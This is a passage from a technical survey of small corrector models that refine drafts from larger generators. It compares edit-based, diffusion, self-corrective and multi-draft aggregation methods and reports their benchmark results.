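Felix removes the phrase list and allows reordering. Its first model tags each token and also predicts which token should come next in the output. Following these pointers gives the new order, so "John and Mary" can become "Mary and John" without any deletions. Where words are missing, Felix inserts blanks, and a second model based on BERT fills them in. The second model's input includes the text on both sides and the words that the first model deleted. It can use any word in its vocabulary, but the version that determines the length of an insertion itself had room for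 only eight tokens at a time, so the nine-word Moon correction would not fit.

Mallinson and colleagues also tested the two models separately. With 450 training examples, Felix merged 17.0% of the sentences correctly. Supplying the correct tags and order raised the score to 67.6%, while supplying the correct insertions raised it only to 17.3%. The main difficulty was therefore choosing what to keep and where to put it. BERT's pretraining had taught it to fill in blanks but not to tag edits. The missing words in this task are often simple ones such as "but" or "because", so a corrector that has to supply facts may instead find insertion harder than tagging and ordering.

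#### Levenshtein Transformer: repeated edits

*Levenshtein Transformer* (Gu, Wang and Zhao, 2019) describes a model that can revise its own edits. In each round, the model deletes tokens, predicts how many blanks to insert in each gap between tokens, and fills them. It stops when a round leaves the text unchanged or when it reaches a fixed limit. The same model can generate text from scratch or edit a draft. In training, it learns to choose the deletions and insertions that bring a text closest to its target in edit distance.

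This model can return a draft unchanged by deleting and inserting nothing, but it has to learn when to do so. Gu and colleagues gave real drafts to a version trained only on translation, and its edits raised the drafts' error rate from 24.5 to 28.7. Human editors had changed only a few words in each draft, and the model had not been trained to make so few changes. After further training on post-editing examples, its error rate fell to 19.2.

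### Refining drafts with diffusion models

Diffusion language models offer another way to keep most of a draft. A common type starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, many at a time, using the text on both sides. Many of these models write blocks from left to right but fill the tokens within each block in parallel. If the model starts from a draft instead of blanks, it can keep most tokens and regenerate the rest.

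It needs a rule for choosing them. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* takes one approach: the 2025 paper computes how probable each existing token is, blanks out those below a threshold and predicts them again. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, replace tokens directly. At each position i, their model finds the most probable token v given the current text. It changes the existing token only if

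v ≠ the existing token and P(v at position i | text) > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the user sets. Otherwise the token stays. The model learns this partly by restoring texts in which random tokens have been replaced.

Chen, Wu and Kawaguchi (2026) use this rule without further training in *Speculative Correction*. In their main test, the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1-flash quickly writes a complete draft in blocks. The same model then edits the draft in up to four passes, with the whole response as context and a threshold of 0.20. The baseline is the same model writing more carefully in blocks, without the final edit. All responses had a limit of 384 tokens.

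| Test | Blocks only | Draft, then refine | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.848 | 0.899 | 1.20× |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.415 | 0.622 | 0.87× |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.545 | 0.693 | 0.91× |

Much of the HumanEval gain came from a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues searched for better settings for the blocks-only method, considering only those that took about as long to run as drafting and refining. This raised its HumanEval score to 0.561 and cut the gain to 0.061, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.030 to 0.159. The gains on GSM8K and MBPP remained after the same check.

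The drafts were worse than the baseline because the model generated them quickly. On GSM8K, 67.7% of 1,115 drafts were right. Refinement corrected 248 of the 360 wrong ones and made only one right answer wrong, so in the terms of the previous section, k was about 0.999 and r about 0.69. Refinement added about 1.6 seconds to the 14.4 that drafting took. When the refiner started from blanks with the same four passes, it scored only 0.004, so it depended almost completely on the draft.

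#### When another model writes the draft

The results are less encouraging when the drafter and refiner differ. Chen and colleagues had LLaDA2.1-mini, with 16 billion parameters, write drafts for the 100-billion-parameter model to refine. On GSM8K, refinement raised the small model's score from 0.703 to 0.752, well below the 0.848 that the large model reached alone. On MATH, a set of harder problems, refinement corrected only 14 of 364 wrong drafts and made three correct ones wrong. The combination ran about twice as fast as the large model alone and scored 0.294, close to the large model's 0.300, but the drafts had already scored 0.272.

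*Speculative Refinement* (Gupta, Trivedi et al., 2026) paired two unrelated models. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote drafts from left to right, and the diffusion model LLaDA-8B regenerated the 60% of tokens about which Phi-2 had been least certain. It also regenerated numbers and mathematical symbols, the two tokens on either side of each, and everything after the first 150 tokens. Refinement raised accuracy on GSM8K from 47.4% for the drafts to 54.3%, compared with 44.8% for LLaDA-8B alone, but lowered accuracy on HumanEval from 44.5% to 25.6%. Uncertainty is a poor indicator of error, since a model can be uncertain about a correct token, and regenerating 60% of a working program gives the refiner many chances to break it.

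Which tokens were regenerated also mattered in *Diffusion In Diffusion* (2026). Regenerating a random half of the draft made the text worse, as did choosing tokens by the model's confidence in the finished draft. Only choosing them by the confidence recorded while the model was writing improved the text.

These diffusion experiments show that keeping most of a draft can save time. They don't test whether a small model can correct a large one, because the refiner was at least as large as the drafter in all of them.

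### The price of a built-in copy operation

Built-in copying helps most when corrections are short and training examples are scarce, and its advantage shrinks as the data grows. With all 4.5 million sentence-merging examples, BERT2BERT matched 63.9% of the targets, more than Felix or LaserTagger, even though it generates every word of its output.

The restrictions also become a bigger handicap as the residual grows. When Aligner turned one sentence of advice about a tablet into a whole paragraph, almost nothing in the draft was worth keeping. A free-form corrector can make such a change as easily as it writes any other paragraph, but it has to learn to copy and generate every unchanged token.

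The model in *Seq2Edits* (Stahlberg and Kumar, 2020) writes a series of operations, each of which copies a stretch of the input, deletes it or replaces it with a new token. It would correct the Moon answer in 11 operations, with one to copy the opening, nine to write the new cause and one to copy the rest, instead of writing all 21 words. It can express any change, because it can always delete the whole draft and write a new one. On grammar correction it was up to 5.2 times as fast as a model that rewrites everything. Users can also penalise returning the text unchanged, which makes the model catch more errors but risks more needless edits.

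This design needs extra output layers for positions and edit types, which an ordinary language model lacks. Stahlberg and Kumar pretrained their own model on 346 million sentences from Wikipedia revisions and from texts translated into German and back. A free-form corrector is considerably easier to build because it can start from any pretrained language model and use ordinary fine-tuning code.

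## Self-corrective learning: training pairs that improve a draft and stay close to it

A free-form corrector learns from pairs of drafts and corrections. Someone usually has to write the corrections, as people and large models did for Aligner. Welleck and colleagues avoid this work with self-corrective learning, which samples many answers to the same question, scores them, and pairs worse answers with better ones that resemble them.

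The resulting corrections can be very small. In one maths problem, Ralph watches television for 4 hours each weekday and 6 hours each weekend day, and the task is to find his weekly total. The draft was a short program that multiplied both numbers by 7. The corrector changed the first 7 to a 5 and the second to a 2, and copied everything else.

### How the method makes its pairs

The method needs a value function, v, which gives every answer a score. For the maths problems, v is 1 if the program runs and prints the known answer, and 0 otherwise. Training then goes as follows:

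1. The generator writes several answers to each training question. The answers and their scores go into a pool.
2. The method pairs each answer with every answer to the same question that has a higher score. These are the value-improving pairs, with the worse answer as the draft and the better one as the target.
3. It samples some of these pairs, favouring large improvements and small edits.
4. The corrector trains on the sampled pairs with the ordinary corrector loss.
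5. The corrector revises answers from the pool, and its outputs join the pool with their own scores. The method then returns to step 2.

In step 3, the probability of choosing the correction y′ for a draft y is

P(y′ | y) ∝ exp(α·[v(y′) − v(y)] + β·s(y, y′)).

The function s measures how similar the two texts are. Raising the weight α makes corrections that improve the score a lot more likely to be chosen, and raising β does the same for corrections that stay close to the draft. Dividing by the sum over the available corrections of y makes the probabilities add to one. In the conference version of the paper, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2023) first draw a question at random, which keeps questions with many pairs from dominating the training.

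The proximity term, β·s, addresses the second section's problem of references written without sight of the draft. In the first round, the generator writes its answers to a question independently, so a better answer picked at random has the same problem. Choosing the better answer most similar to the draft gives the corrector a target that resembles an edit.

### An example with three answers

Suppose the task is to write a sentence containing the words "dog", "park", "ball" and "child", and the score is the share of these words that the sentence includes. The pool holds three answers:

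- A: "A dog runs in the park." (score 0.5)
- B: "A dog chases a ball in the park." (score 0.75)
- C: "At the park, a child throws a ball to her dog." (score 1)

There are three value-improving pairs, A→B, A→C and B→C. When A is the draft, the method has to choose between B and C. The formula works with any similarity function, so let s be one minus the edit distance in words, divided by the length of the longer sentence. Turning A into B takes three edits, so s = 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. Turning A into C takes ten, so s = 1 − 10/11, or about 0.09. With α = 4, the probabilities are:

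| β | A→B | A→C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 73% |
| 4 | 76% | 24% |
| 8 | 96% | 4% |

Without the proximity term, the corrector would mostly learn to replace A with a completely new sentence that scores full marks. With β = 4, it mostly learns to add the ball and leave the rest unchanged. But B still lacks a child, so with a high β the corrector can learn edits that fix only part of the draft. Welleck and colleagues can partly make up for this by running the corrector several times, and it learns the second step from the pair B→C.

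When the score is either 0 or 1, as in the maths problems, every available correction of a wrong program raises the score by 1. Which correction the method picks therefore depends only on β, not α.

### Correcting every draft or only the wrong ones

In each training pair, the correction must score strictly higher than the draft, so a draft is never paired with itself. In the maths experiments, every draft in the training data is therefore wrong.

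Welleck and colleagues tested the consequences by having the corrector revise every draft once, and then having it revise only the wrong drafts, which they identified with the known answers. The generator and the corrector were both versions of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the corrector started from the generator's fine-tuned weights. MultiArith is a set of arithmetic word problems, and the four-dataset mix combines it with three similar sets.

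| Test | Drafts | Every draft corrected | Only wrong drafts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.00% | 98.33% | 99.17% |
| Four-dataset mix | 49.02% | 73.53% | 78.24% |
| GSM8K | 8.57% | 21.26% | 24.22% |

The corrector does the same thing to the wrong drafts in both cases, so the gap between the last two columns comes entirely from correct drafts that it made wrong. On GSM8K the gap is 2.96 points, and only 8.57% of the drafts were correct to begin with, so the corrector made about 35% of the correct drafts wrong. It fixed about 17% of the wrong ones.

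| Test | Right drafts spoiled | Wrong drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 1.4% | 98% |
| Four-dataset mix | 9.6% | 57% |
| GSM8K | 35% | 17% |

Over-correction was worst on the hardest problems, where the corrector was also worst at fixing wrong drafts. Accuracy on GSM8K still more than doubled, because more than 90% of the drafts were wrong, so the corrector had few correct ones to break.

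Correcting only the wrong drafts is realistic when a computer can identify them without knowing the ideal answer, for example by checking whether a sentence contains four given words or whether a program passes its tests. Checking a solution to a maths problem requires the correct answer, so 24.22% is a ceiling for this corrector, and a user would get 21.26%.

Another experiment on the four-dataset mix shows how much of the harm comes from not knowing which drafts are right. Welleck and colleagues had GPT-3 comment on each draft, for example that the program should subtract 3, or that it was correct. Without comments, accuracy after up to five rounds of correction was 74.31% when the corrector revised every draft and 79.80% when it revised only wrong ones. With comments, the figures were 81.76% and 82.35%, so the gap narrowed from 5.49 to 0.59 points. But GPT-3 was given the right solution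 when it wrote the comments, even at test time. Welleck and colleagues accept that the comments could leak the solution and treat the maths result only as a test of feasibility.

### Does the pair of small models beat one larger model?

The generator and corrector have 2.6 billion parameters in total and together scored 21.26% on GSM8K. A single fine-tuned GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters scored 18.80%. A 6-billion-parameter OpenAI model scored 20.00%, but it learned from solutions written in words, not as programs.

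This is some evidence that splitting the work into drafting and correcting uses a given number of parameters well. But the corrector also had more training, on a pool that kept growing with newly found correct programs. Other researchers had trained the 2.7-billion-parameter model on extra programs that it had sampled itself, and its score rose only to 19.50%, so more data of this sort may not be enough to explain the result. A cleaner test, which Welleck and colleagues don't report, would train the 1.3-billion-parameter model on the corrector's own targets without showing it the drafts.

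### What each part of the method contributes

Welleck and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect on the four-dataset mix and on CommonGen. CommonGen is a task like the dog-and-ball example, and its score is the percentage of required words that appear in the output.

| Version | Four-dataset mix | CommonGen |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts alone | 49.02% | 91.38% |
| Full method | 78.24% | 94.55% |
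| Pairs sampled uniformly | 77.25% | 93.49% |
| No requirement that the score improves | 62.35% | 91.76% |

The requirement that the target score higher than the draft matters most. Without it, the corrector also trains on pairs that turn a right answer into a wrong one, and almost all of the gain on CommonGen disappears. The maths score stays well above that of the drafts, but this is less impressive than it looks because the test revised only wrong drafts. Revising them could not lower the score, and even random new attempts could raise it.

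Sampling pairs uniformly removes both the α and β terms, so either could account for the lost point on CommonGen. In the maths problems, α doesn't affect the choice of correction, so the comparison nearly isolates the proximity term, β. Uniform sampling scored 0.99 points lower there, which is five problems if the test set had 510, a size that fits the published percentages.

Proximity may matter more than this test shows. The programs are only a few lines long, so two correct programs for the same problem resemble each other anyway. The test also left correct drafts alone, so it could not detect whether training on small edits reduces the damage a corrector does to good drafts, which may be the main benefit of such training. The choice of pairs could matter much more for long answers that can be phrased well in many ways.

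Adding the corrector's own outputs to the pool helped more. Without this step, accuracy on GSM8K was 17.60% instead of 23.96%, again with only wrong drafts corrected. This is probably because a question produces no pairs until the pool contains a right answer to it. The generator is right less than 9% of the time, so it leaves many questions without a right answer, and the corrector can find some of the missing ones.

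### Correcting much larger generators

After training the corrector on drafts from the small GPT-Neo, Welleck and colleagues applied it to the original GPT-3 and to GPT-3 Instruct, the version from the second section, which was trained further to follow instructions. The corrector again revised only wrong drafts.

| Generator | Test | Drafts | After correction | Wrong drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
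| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Four-dataset mix | 49.02% | 78.24% | 57% |
| GPT-3 | Four-dataset mix | 46.70% | 80.00% | 62% |
| GPT-3 Instruct | Four-dataset mix | 84.90% | 90.90% | 40% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | GSM8K | 8.57% | 24.22% | 17% |
| GPT-3 | GSM8K | 6.96% | 24.30% | 19% |
| GPT-3 Instruct | GSM8K | 36.80% | 45.00% | 13% |

The corrector transferred surprisingly well to the new generators. Training it on GPT-3 Instruct's drafts from the start raised the results only a little, to 92.75% on the mix and 45.92% on GSM8K. How much the corrector helps seems to depend on the generator's quality, not its size. The original GPT-3 made about as many mistakes as GPT-Neo, and the corrector repaired a similar share of both models' mistakes. It repaired a smaller share of GPT-3 Instruct's mistakes, which fits the idea that stronger models make deeper errors.

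In practice nobody would have the known answers, and if the small corrector revised every draft, it might make the larger model's results worse. If it spoiled GPT-3 Instruct's right drafts at the same rates as GPT-Neo's, accuracy would fall from 84.9% to about 82.7% on the mix and from 36.8% to about 32.3% on GSM8K. The true rates of spoiled drafts could be lower, since GPT-3 Instruct's right answers may be clearer.

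#### Removing toxic language

In a test on toxic language, the corrector revised every draft. The generator continued a passage, and the value function was a score from Perspective API, a service that rates how offensive a text is. The corrector was GPT-2 Large, trained on drafts from another copy of the same model. With that copy as the generator, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52.0% to 2.6%. When the same corrector revised the output of GPT-3, the toxicity measure fell from 0.182 to 0.025.

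This is limited evidence that a small model can correct a much larger one without help, because any inoffensive continuation scores well, whether or not it keeps what the draft said. In one published example, the draft had a politician calling the Trump administration idiots and clowns. The corrector instead had her dismiss the administration's support for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that Trump had in fact abandoned. The correction kept almost none of the draft's wording. The proximity term only makes similar pairs more likely in training, and the value function doesn't measure whether a statement is true.

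### Later tests on stronger models

All of these generators date from 2022 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. No one seems to have published a repetition of the full method, with a separate small corrector and a growing pool, on a strong recent generator. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) comes nearest, with a test of a simplified version. They paired a model's wrong answers with right ones and trained that same model on the pairs, without a separate corrector or new answers added during training.

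After training on these pairs, Gemini 1.5 Flash raised its accuracy on MATH from 52.4% on the first attempt to 54.2% on the second. It corrected wrong answers to 5.4% of the problems and made right answers wrong on 3.6%. Before this training, a second attempt had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. The improvement came mainly from spoiling fewer right answers, as the model corrected hardly more wrong ones than before.

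Kumar and colleagues also added pairs in which both answers were right, which is close to adding identity pairs. The model stopped over-correcting, but it also stopped fixing wrong answers, and accuracy was 55.0% on both attempts. The mixture of pairs needs care because a model can do well on much of its training data by never changing its answer.

The programming tests show the same difference between correcting only wrong drafts and correcting every draft. After the same training, Gemini 1.0 Pro's success rate at repairing another model's programs, all known to be wrong, rose from 47.3% to 59.8%. The other model was PaLM 2. But when Gemini revised its own programs on HumanEval without knowing which were wrong, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

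Part of this failure may not apply to a separate corrector. During training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its new first attempts, because training changed the kinds of mistakes it made. Training a separate corrector doesn't change the generator, so the drafts contain the same kinds of mistakes until a developer replaces the generator.

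Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, trained two small models to correct themselves. They found notable gains when a GPT-4-based verifier chose which answers to revise, but limited gains when the small models chose for themselves. A developer with a reliable check can therefore use self-corrective learning much as Welleck and colleagues describe it. Without one, the corrector also has to learn from its training data when to leave a draft alone, and value-improving pairs contain no examples of that.

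## LMCor: a corrector compared with a generator of the same size

*Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* compares its corrector, LMCor, with the same base model trained to do each task without drafts from PaLM-62B. Welleck and colleagues don't report this kind of comparison for their corrector. LMCor is a version of T5, an open Google model that turns one text into another. It has 250 million parameters and corrects the outputs of PaLM-62B, a Google model about 250 times as large.

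LMCor is designed to combine two sources of knowledge. PaLM has learned far more about language than a small model has, but it learned each task only from a few solved examples in its prompt. The small model can train on the whole dataset, which may contain many thousands of examples.

### One model trained twice

The direct T5 sees only the question. LMCor has the usual corrector loss, with room for more than one draft:

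−log P(reference | question, candidate 1, …, candidate k).

PaLM wrote several drafts, called candidates, for the same question. LMCor's input is a single text containing the question followed by the candidates, with a separator before each candidate. The single-candidate version (k = 1) is an ordinary corrector, while the multiple-candidate version can combine parts of different candidates.

In grammar correction, the "question" is the faulty sentence. An invented example is "She go to school by foot every days." One candidate might be "She goes to school by foot every day", and another "She goes to school on foot every days." Each contains a mistake, but a corrector can take "every day" from the first and "on foot" from the second.

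Both versions of T5 train on the same target, the reference answer from the dataset. These references were written without sight of PaLM's drafts, so the argument about such references applies here. The shared target makes the comparison fair, because the two models differ only in their input. It also means that LMCor trains on an identity pair only when PaLM's draft matches the reference exactly.

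Grammar correction is an unusual test of a draft's value because the faulty sentence already contains most of the right answer. The direct T5 can copy from that sentence just as LMCor can, so PaLM's draft mainly adds a second suggestion of which words to change.

### Grammar correction

The score for this task, F0.5, combines precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of the system's changes that match the reference changes, and recall, R, is the share of the reference changes that the system made. The formula is

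F0.5 = 1.25·P·R / (0.25·P + R),

which gives precision more weight. The invented sentence needs three changes. A system that makes two of them and nothing else has P = 1 and R = 2/3, so it scores 0.91. A system that makes all three but also changes a correct word has P = 3/4 and R = 1, and scores 0.79. F0.5 therefore penalises one case of over-correction more than one missed mistake. Published scores are usually multiplied by 100.

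| System | F0.5 |
|---|---|
| Direct T5, 250 million parameters | 59.38 |
| PaLM-62B | 59.92 |
| LMCor, 250 million parameters | 62.48 |

LMCor scored 3.1 points more than the direct T5 and 2.6 more than PaLM.

This is good evidence that drafts help a small model, but correction may not fully explain the gain. The direct T5 and PaLM had almost the same score but very different training, so they probably made different mistakes. Combining two such systems often gives a better result than either alone, even when correcting and generating are equally hard. PaLM was also given only a few examples of how the dataset's annotators correct sentences, so some of LMCor's gain may come from learning the annotators' style. A PaLM trained on the full dataset might have left much less to correct.

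Running PaLM extra times to produce more candidates brought no practical benefit here. The single-candidate and multiple-candidate versions scored within 0.01 points of each other.

### Less data and a larger model

With only 1,000 training examples, LMCor led the direct T5 by 15 points instead of three. PaLM's draft therefore replaces a lot of training data, much as LaserTagger's tags did. It already contains most of the corrections, so the small model doesn't have to learn them from the references.

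However, with 1,000 training examples, both small models scored lower than PaLM, so users would have been better off with PaLM's unedited output. LMCor could have matched PaLM by copying PaLM's draft every time, but 1,000 examples were too few to teach it even that. Nothing in LMCor's design favours copying, and its training has no identity warm-up, which is a first phase on identity pairs alone, like the one Ji and colleagues use for Aligner.

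The benefit also shrank as the corrector grew. At 11 billion parameters it was half a point, a difference that a different training run might remove. The larger T5 can probably infer most of what is in PaLM's draft without seeing it, so the draft gives it less usable information.

These results don't show how many parameters a draft saves. To find out, researchers would have to train direct models of several sizes and identify the smallest one that reaches LMCor's 62.48.

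### When drafts made the result worse

*Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* tests a small corrector on four tasks: grammar correction, describing restaurants from structured data, translation, and summarising news articles. It reports that the corrector matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning overall, but not on summarisation.

XSum is a collection of BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. A common metric for XSum is ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of neighbouring words a summary shares with the reference summary. Suppose the reference is "A man has died in a house fire" and the score gives precision and recall equal weight. The summary "A man died in a house fire" shares five pairs and scores 77 out of 100. "A blaze at a home has killed a man" means the same but shares only one pair and scores 13.

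The direct T5 had a ROUGE-2 score of 16.98 on XSum, and LMCor scored 16.50. A news summary can take many forms, unlike a corrected sentence, so PaLM's wording is little help in predicting the BBC's. The direct T5 had learned the BBC's style from the full training set, while LMCor may have borrowed phrases from PaLM's drafts, which were in a different style.

LMCor evidently didn't learn to ignore unhelpful drafts. The difference is only about half a point, though, and ROUGE-2 doesn't measure whether a summary is true. If PaLM's drafts made the summaries more accurate but moved them away from the BBC's wording, the ROUGE-2 score would still fall.

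#### A stronger generator

The researchers also changed the generator without retraining LMCor. With PaLM-540B, the corrector lowered the score.

| Generator | Draft | LMCor with one candidate | LMCor with several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-62B | 59.92 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 65.37 | 63.55 | 65.16 |

LMCor benefited from the better drafts but didn't follow them closely enough to improve as much as they did. PaLM's own score rose by 5.45 points from the smaller version to the larger. LMCor's rose by about 2.7 points with several candidates, about half as much, and by 1.1 with one, about a fifth as much.

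A likely reason is that LMCor learned how often to override the generator from PaLM-62B's outputs. When PaLM-62B leaves a phrase unchanged that T5 would correct, T5 may often be right. PaLM-540B makes fewer mistakes, so overriding it just as readily does more harm. Several candidates help because their agreement indicates how confident the generator is. A change that all of them make is probably good, whereas a single candidate doesn't show which changes are doubtful.

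LMCor was more robust to changes in the prompt, which suggests that small changes in the drafts' style matter less than a change in their quality. *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* presents the corrector as a module that users can attach to different large models. The results for PaLM-540B support this only in the sense that the corrector still runs with a new generator. A user has to check whether it improves that generator's answers.

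### A newer comparison with eight drafts

T5 and PaLM are old models, and the scores for grammar and summaries depend on matching a reference. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a newer model and maths problems that have one right answer. Their corrector, AggLM, is Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters. It reads a problem and eight candidate solutions, then writes a final solution. The instructions include a warning that any, all or none of the candidates may be right.

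AggLM has no reference text to imitate. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. For each set of candidates, AggLM writes eight answers, and each gets a reward of 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. If r is the reward of one answer, training adjusts the probability of that answer according to

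(r − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight.

A right answer therefore becomes more likely when most of the others in its group were wrong. AggLM can also word its solution in any way, so the difficulty with XSum's references doesn't arise.

As a control, Zhao and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-1.7B to solve the same problems without drafts. The test problems came from four recent editions of American high-school contests, with 30 problems in each. On AIME 2025, one of the four, the trained solver got 37.19% right and AggLM got 50.00%. The table gives the averages over all four.

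| System | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solver, one answer | 33.0% | 34.5% |
| Corrector, eight drafts | 41.5% | 46.5% |

The 12-point gap after training exaggerates the benefit of correcting, because the solver has one attempt at each problem while the corrector receives eight attempts by the untrained solver. Taking the most common of those eight answers, without a corrector, gives 42.4%, about four points below AggLM. The fairest comparison would be with the most common of eight answers from the trained solver, which might score slightly higher than 42.4%.

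Training on the same problems raised the corrector's score by 5.1 points and the solver's by only 1.5. Correcting drafts may be easier to learn, but the corrector also had more room to improve, because Qwen3-1.7B had already had a great deal of training in solving maths problems and probably much less in comparing solutions.

AggLM also used fewer tokens, about 3,400 per problem including its reasoning, compared with 10,800 for one solution from scratch. This is more direct evidence that a draft reduces the work of answering, although generating the eight drafts takes about 87,000 tokens before the corrector starts.

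#### Correcting a larger model

Zhao and colleagues then gave AggLM eight solutions from Qwen3-8B, a model nearly five times its size, without further training.

| Test | One answer from Qwen3-8B | Majority vote | AggLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.17% | 81.61% | 82.38% |
| AIME 2025 | 69.27% | 78.70% | 79.70% |
| HMMT 2024 | 41.61% | 44.58% | 53.01% |
| HMMT 2025 | 45.99% | 56.35% | 60.66% |

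AggLM improved on the larger model in all four tests, unlike LMCor with PaLM-540B. But on the two AIME tests, nearly all of the gain came from taking a majority vote over eight answers, and AggLM added at most one point to that. It added more on the problems from HMMT (a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT), where the larger model was right less often. AggLM's lead over the vote was also generally largest when the eight answers disagreed.

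### Choosing a draft or repairing it

A corrector that reads several drafts can succeed without repairing any of them, by finding and copying one that is already right. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They trained correctors with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to read five answers from a 7-billion-parameter model in the Qwen2.5 family. They used much the same training method as AggLM.

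On Olympiad, a set of difficult contest problems, the right answer was among the five drafts for 42.9% of problems, and the 3-billion-parameter corrector copied it about four times out of five. For the other 57.1%, all the drafts were marked wrong, and the corrector found the right answer only about one time in twelve. Even this figure is too high, because when Qi and colleagues read such cases from their tests, most of the drafts did contain the right answer, but in a format that their program had failed to recognise. On AIME 2024, the corrector never found an answer that was missing from the drafts.

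Choosing among drafts seems to need very little capacity. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of maths problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer from the 7B generator | 45.5% |
| Majority vote over five answers | 49.7% |
| Corrector, 0.5B | 54.7% |
| Corrector, 1.5B | 54.1% |
| Corrector, 3B | 56.1% |
| At least one of the five answers right | 59.7% |

Making the corrector six times as large raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, and the middle-sized corrector did slightly worse than the smallest. During training, the correctors also stopped writing out their reasoning and often repeated the instructions before answering. A version that answered without any reasoning did only slightly worse.

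Training was essential, however. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that was instructed, but not trained, to pick the most consistent of the five answers averaged 28.7%, much lower than the generator's first answer. A small model may choose badly without training even if it has enough capacity to choose well.

The correctors' lead over the majority vote shrank when the generator changed. Qi and colleagues applied the same correctors to five answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another developer. The 3-billion-parameter corrector's lead fell from 6.5 points to 2.5, and the smallest one's fell from 5.0 to 0.7. The larger corrector's extra capacity may have helped it handle unfamiliar drafts, although one change of generator is weak evidence.

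Qi and colleagues also compared their 3-billion-parameter corrector with published results for reinforcement learning applied directly to the generators, which had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Training the generators worked slightly better, but the corrector leaves their weights unchanged, so it is useful to someone who can't change them.

A corrector with one draft can't choose among answers. It has to accept the draft or produce a new answer, and the Olympiad results suggest that producing a new one is much harder. But Zhao and colleagues give an example in which AggLM read eight wrong solutions to a geometry problem and still worked out the right answer, 510. In its reasoning it considered accepting one draft's answer of 508, and it remained unsure to the end.

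### How many right drafts to include in training

LMCor learns from the drafts PaLM produces, while a corrector for restaurant reviews learned from drafts with deliberate mistakes. Its task is to list the opinions in a sentence, giving four items for each: the thing discussed, its category, the words that express the opinion, and whether the opinion is positive, negative or neutral. For "The sushi was fresh but overpriced", the correct list contains a positive opinion about food quality and a negative one about food prices.

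The generator and the corrector are T5 models of the same size, and the corrector starts from the generator's trained weights. The generator writes its list from left to right, so an early mistake can cause errors in later items. The corrector reads the complete list and writes a new one in a single pass.

To make the drafts, the developers gave DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, a sentence and its correct list, and asked for five wrong versions and an unchanged copy. Each mistake replaces one item with a plausible alternative, such as "food general" for "food quality". The target is always the correct list, so most of each draft is worth copying. Aligner's annotators improved existing drafts, whereas DeepSeek-R1 starts from the correct answer and makes it slightly worse. This produces small residuals without anyone having to correct a generator's output.

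The complete system did better than strong earlier systems on two collections of restaurant reviews. But a much larger model helped train the corrector, and the corrector and generator together have twice the parameters of the generator alone. The result is therefore more informative about a useful way to make training pairs than about how much capacity correction needs.

The recipe gives one identity pair for every five wrong drafts. If a developer uses the pairs in this ratio with equal weight, the corrector learns that 83% of drafts are wrong. If the generator is actually right half the time, the corrector will far too often change drafts that look equally likely to be right or wrong.

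Giving identity pairs more weight can offset this. Multiply the loss on each identity pair by w, and let p be the share of the generator's drafts that are right. The weighted training mix matches the real one when w/5 = p/(1 − p), so

w = 5p/(1 − p).

An identity pair should count five times as much as a wrong draft if half the drafts are right, and 45 times as much if 90% are right. This calculation ignores how realistic the mistakes are. DeepSeek-R1 may plant mistakes that the generator never makes, and the corrector would then learn to correct the wrong mistakes even with the right weight.

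Matching the real mix may not be the best way to train, either. Zhao and colleagues tested a related choice with AggLM. They called a set of eight drafts easy if its most common answer was right, and hard otherwise. An easy set usually rewards the corrector for keeping the most common answer, much as an identity pair does, while a hard set rewards it for choosing a different one. They kept all the hard sets and varied the number of easy ones.

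| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 41.5% |
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 45.7% |
| 10 | 46.4% |
| 20 | 45.9% |
| 50 | 46.5% |
| 270 (all of them) | 43.0% |

Training on hard sets alone was almost useless. The corrector rarely finds the right answer to them, and when all eight of its attempts fail, the attempts get equal rewards and the corrector learns nothing from that set. Including every easy set was nearly as bad, probably because the corrector can do well on most of them by agreeing with the majority. Similarly, when Kumar and colleagues added pairs of right answers, Gemini learned to leave everything unchanged.

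The exact ratio hardly mattered between these extremes, and even five easy sets per hundred hard ones gave most of the benefit. AggLM is trained with rewards, so the best ratio may differ for a corrector trained on written targets.

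## Placing a corrector behind a closed model such as GPT-4

The developer of a closed model withholds its weights, so users can't retrain it freely, but they can pass its answers to their own corrector. Ji and colleagues did this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

No one seems to have published a test of a small trained corrector on a closed model released in 2025 or 2026, although a brief search could easily miss one. The older results are also becoming hard to repeat, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

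### What the interface has to return

A corrector needs only the question and the finished draft. Some other ways of steering a model need more. Ji and colleagues mention a method called IPA, in which a small model adjusts the large model's choice of every token by multiplying the two models' probabilities:

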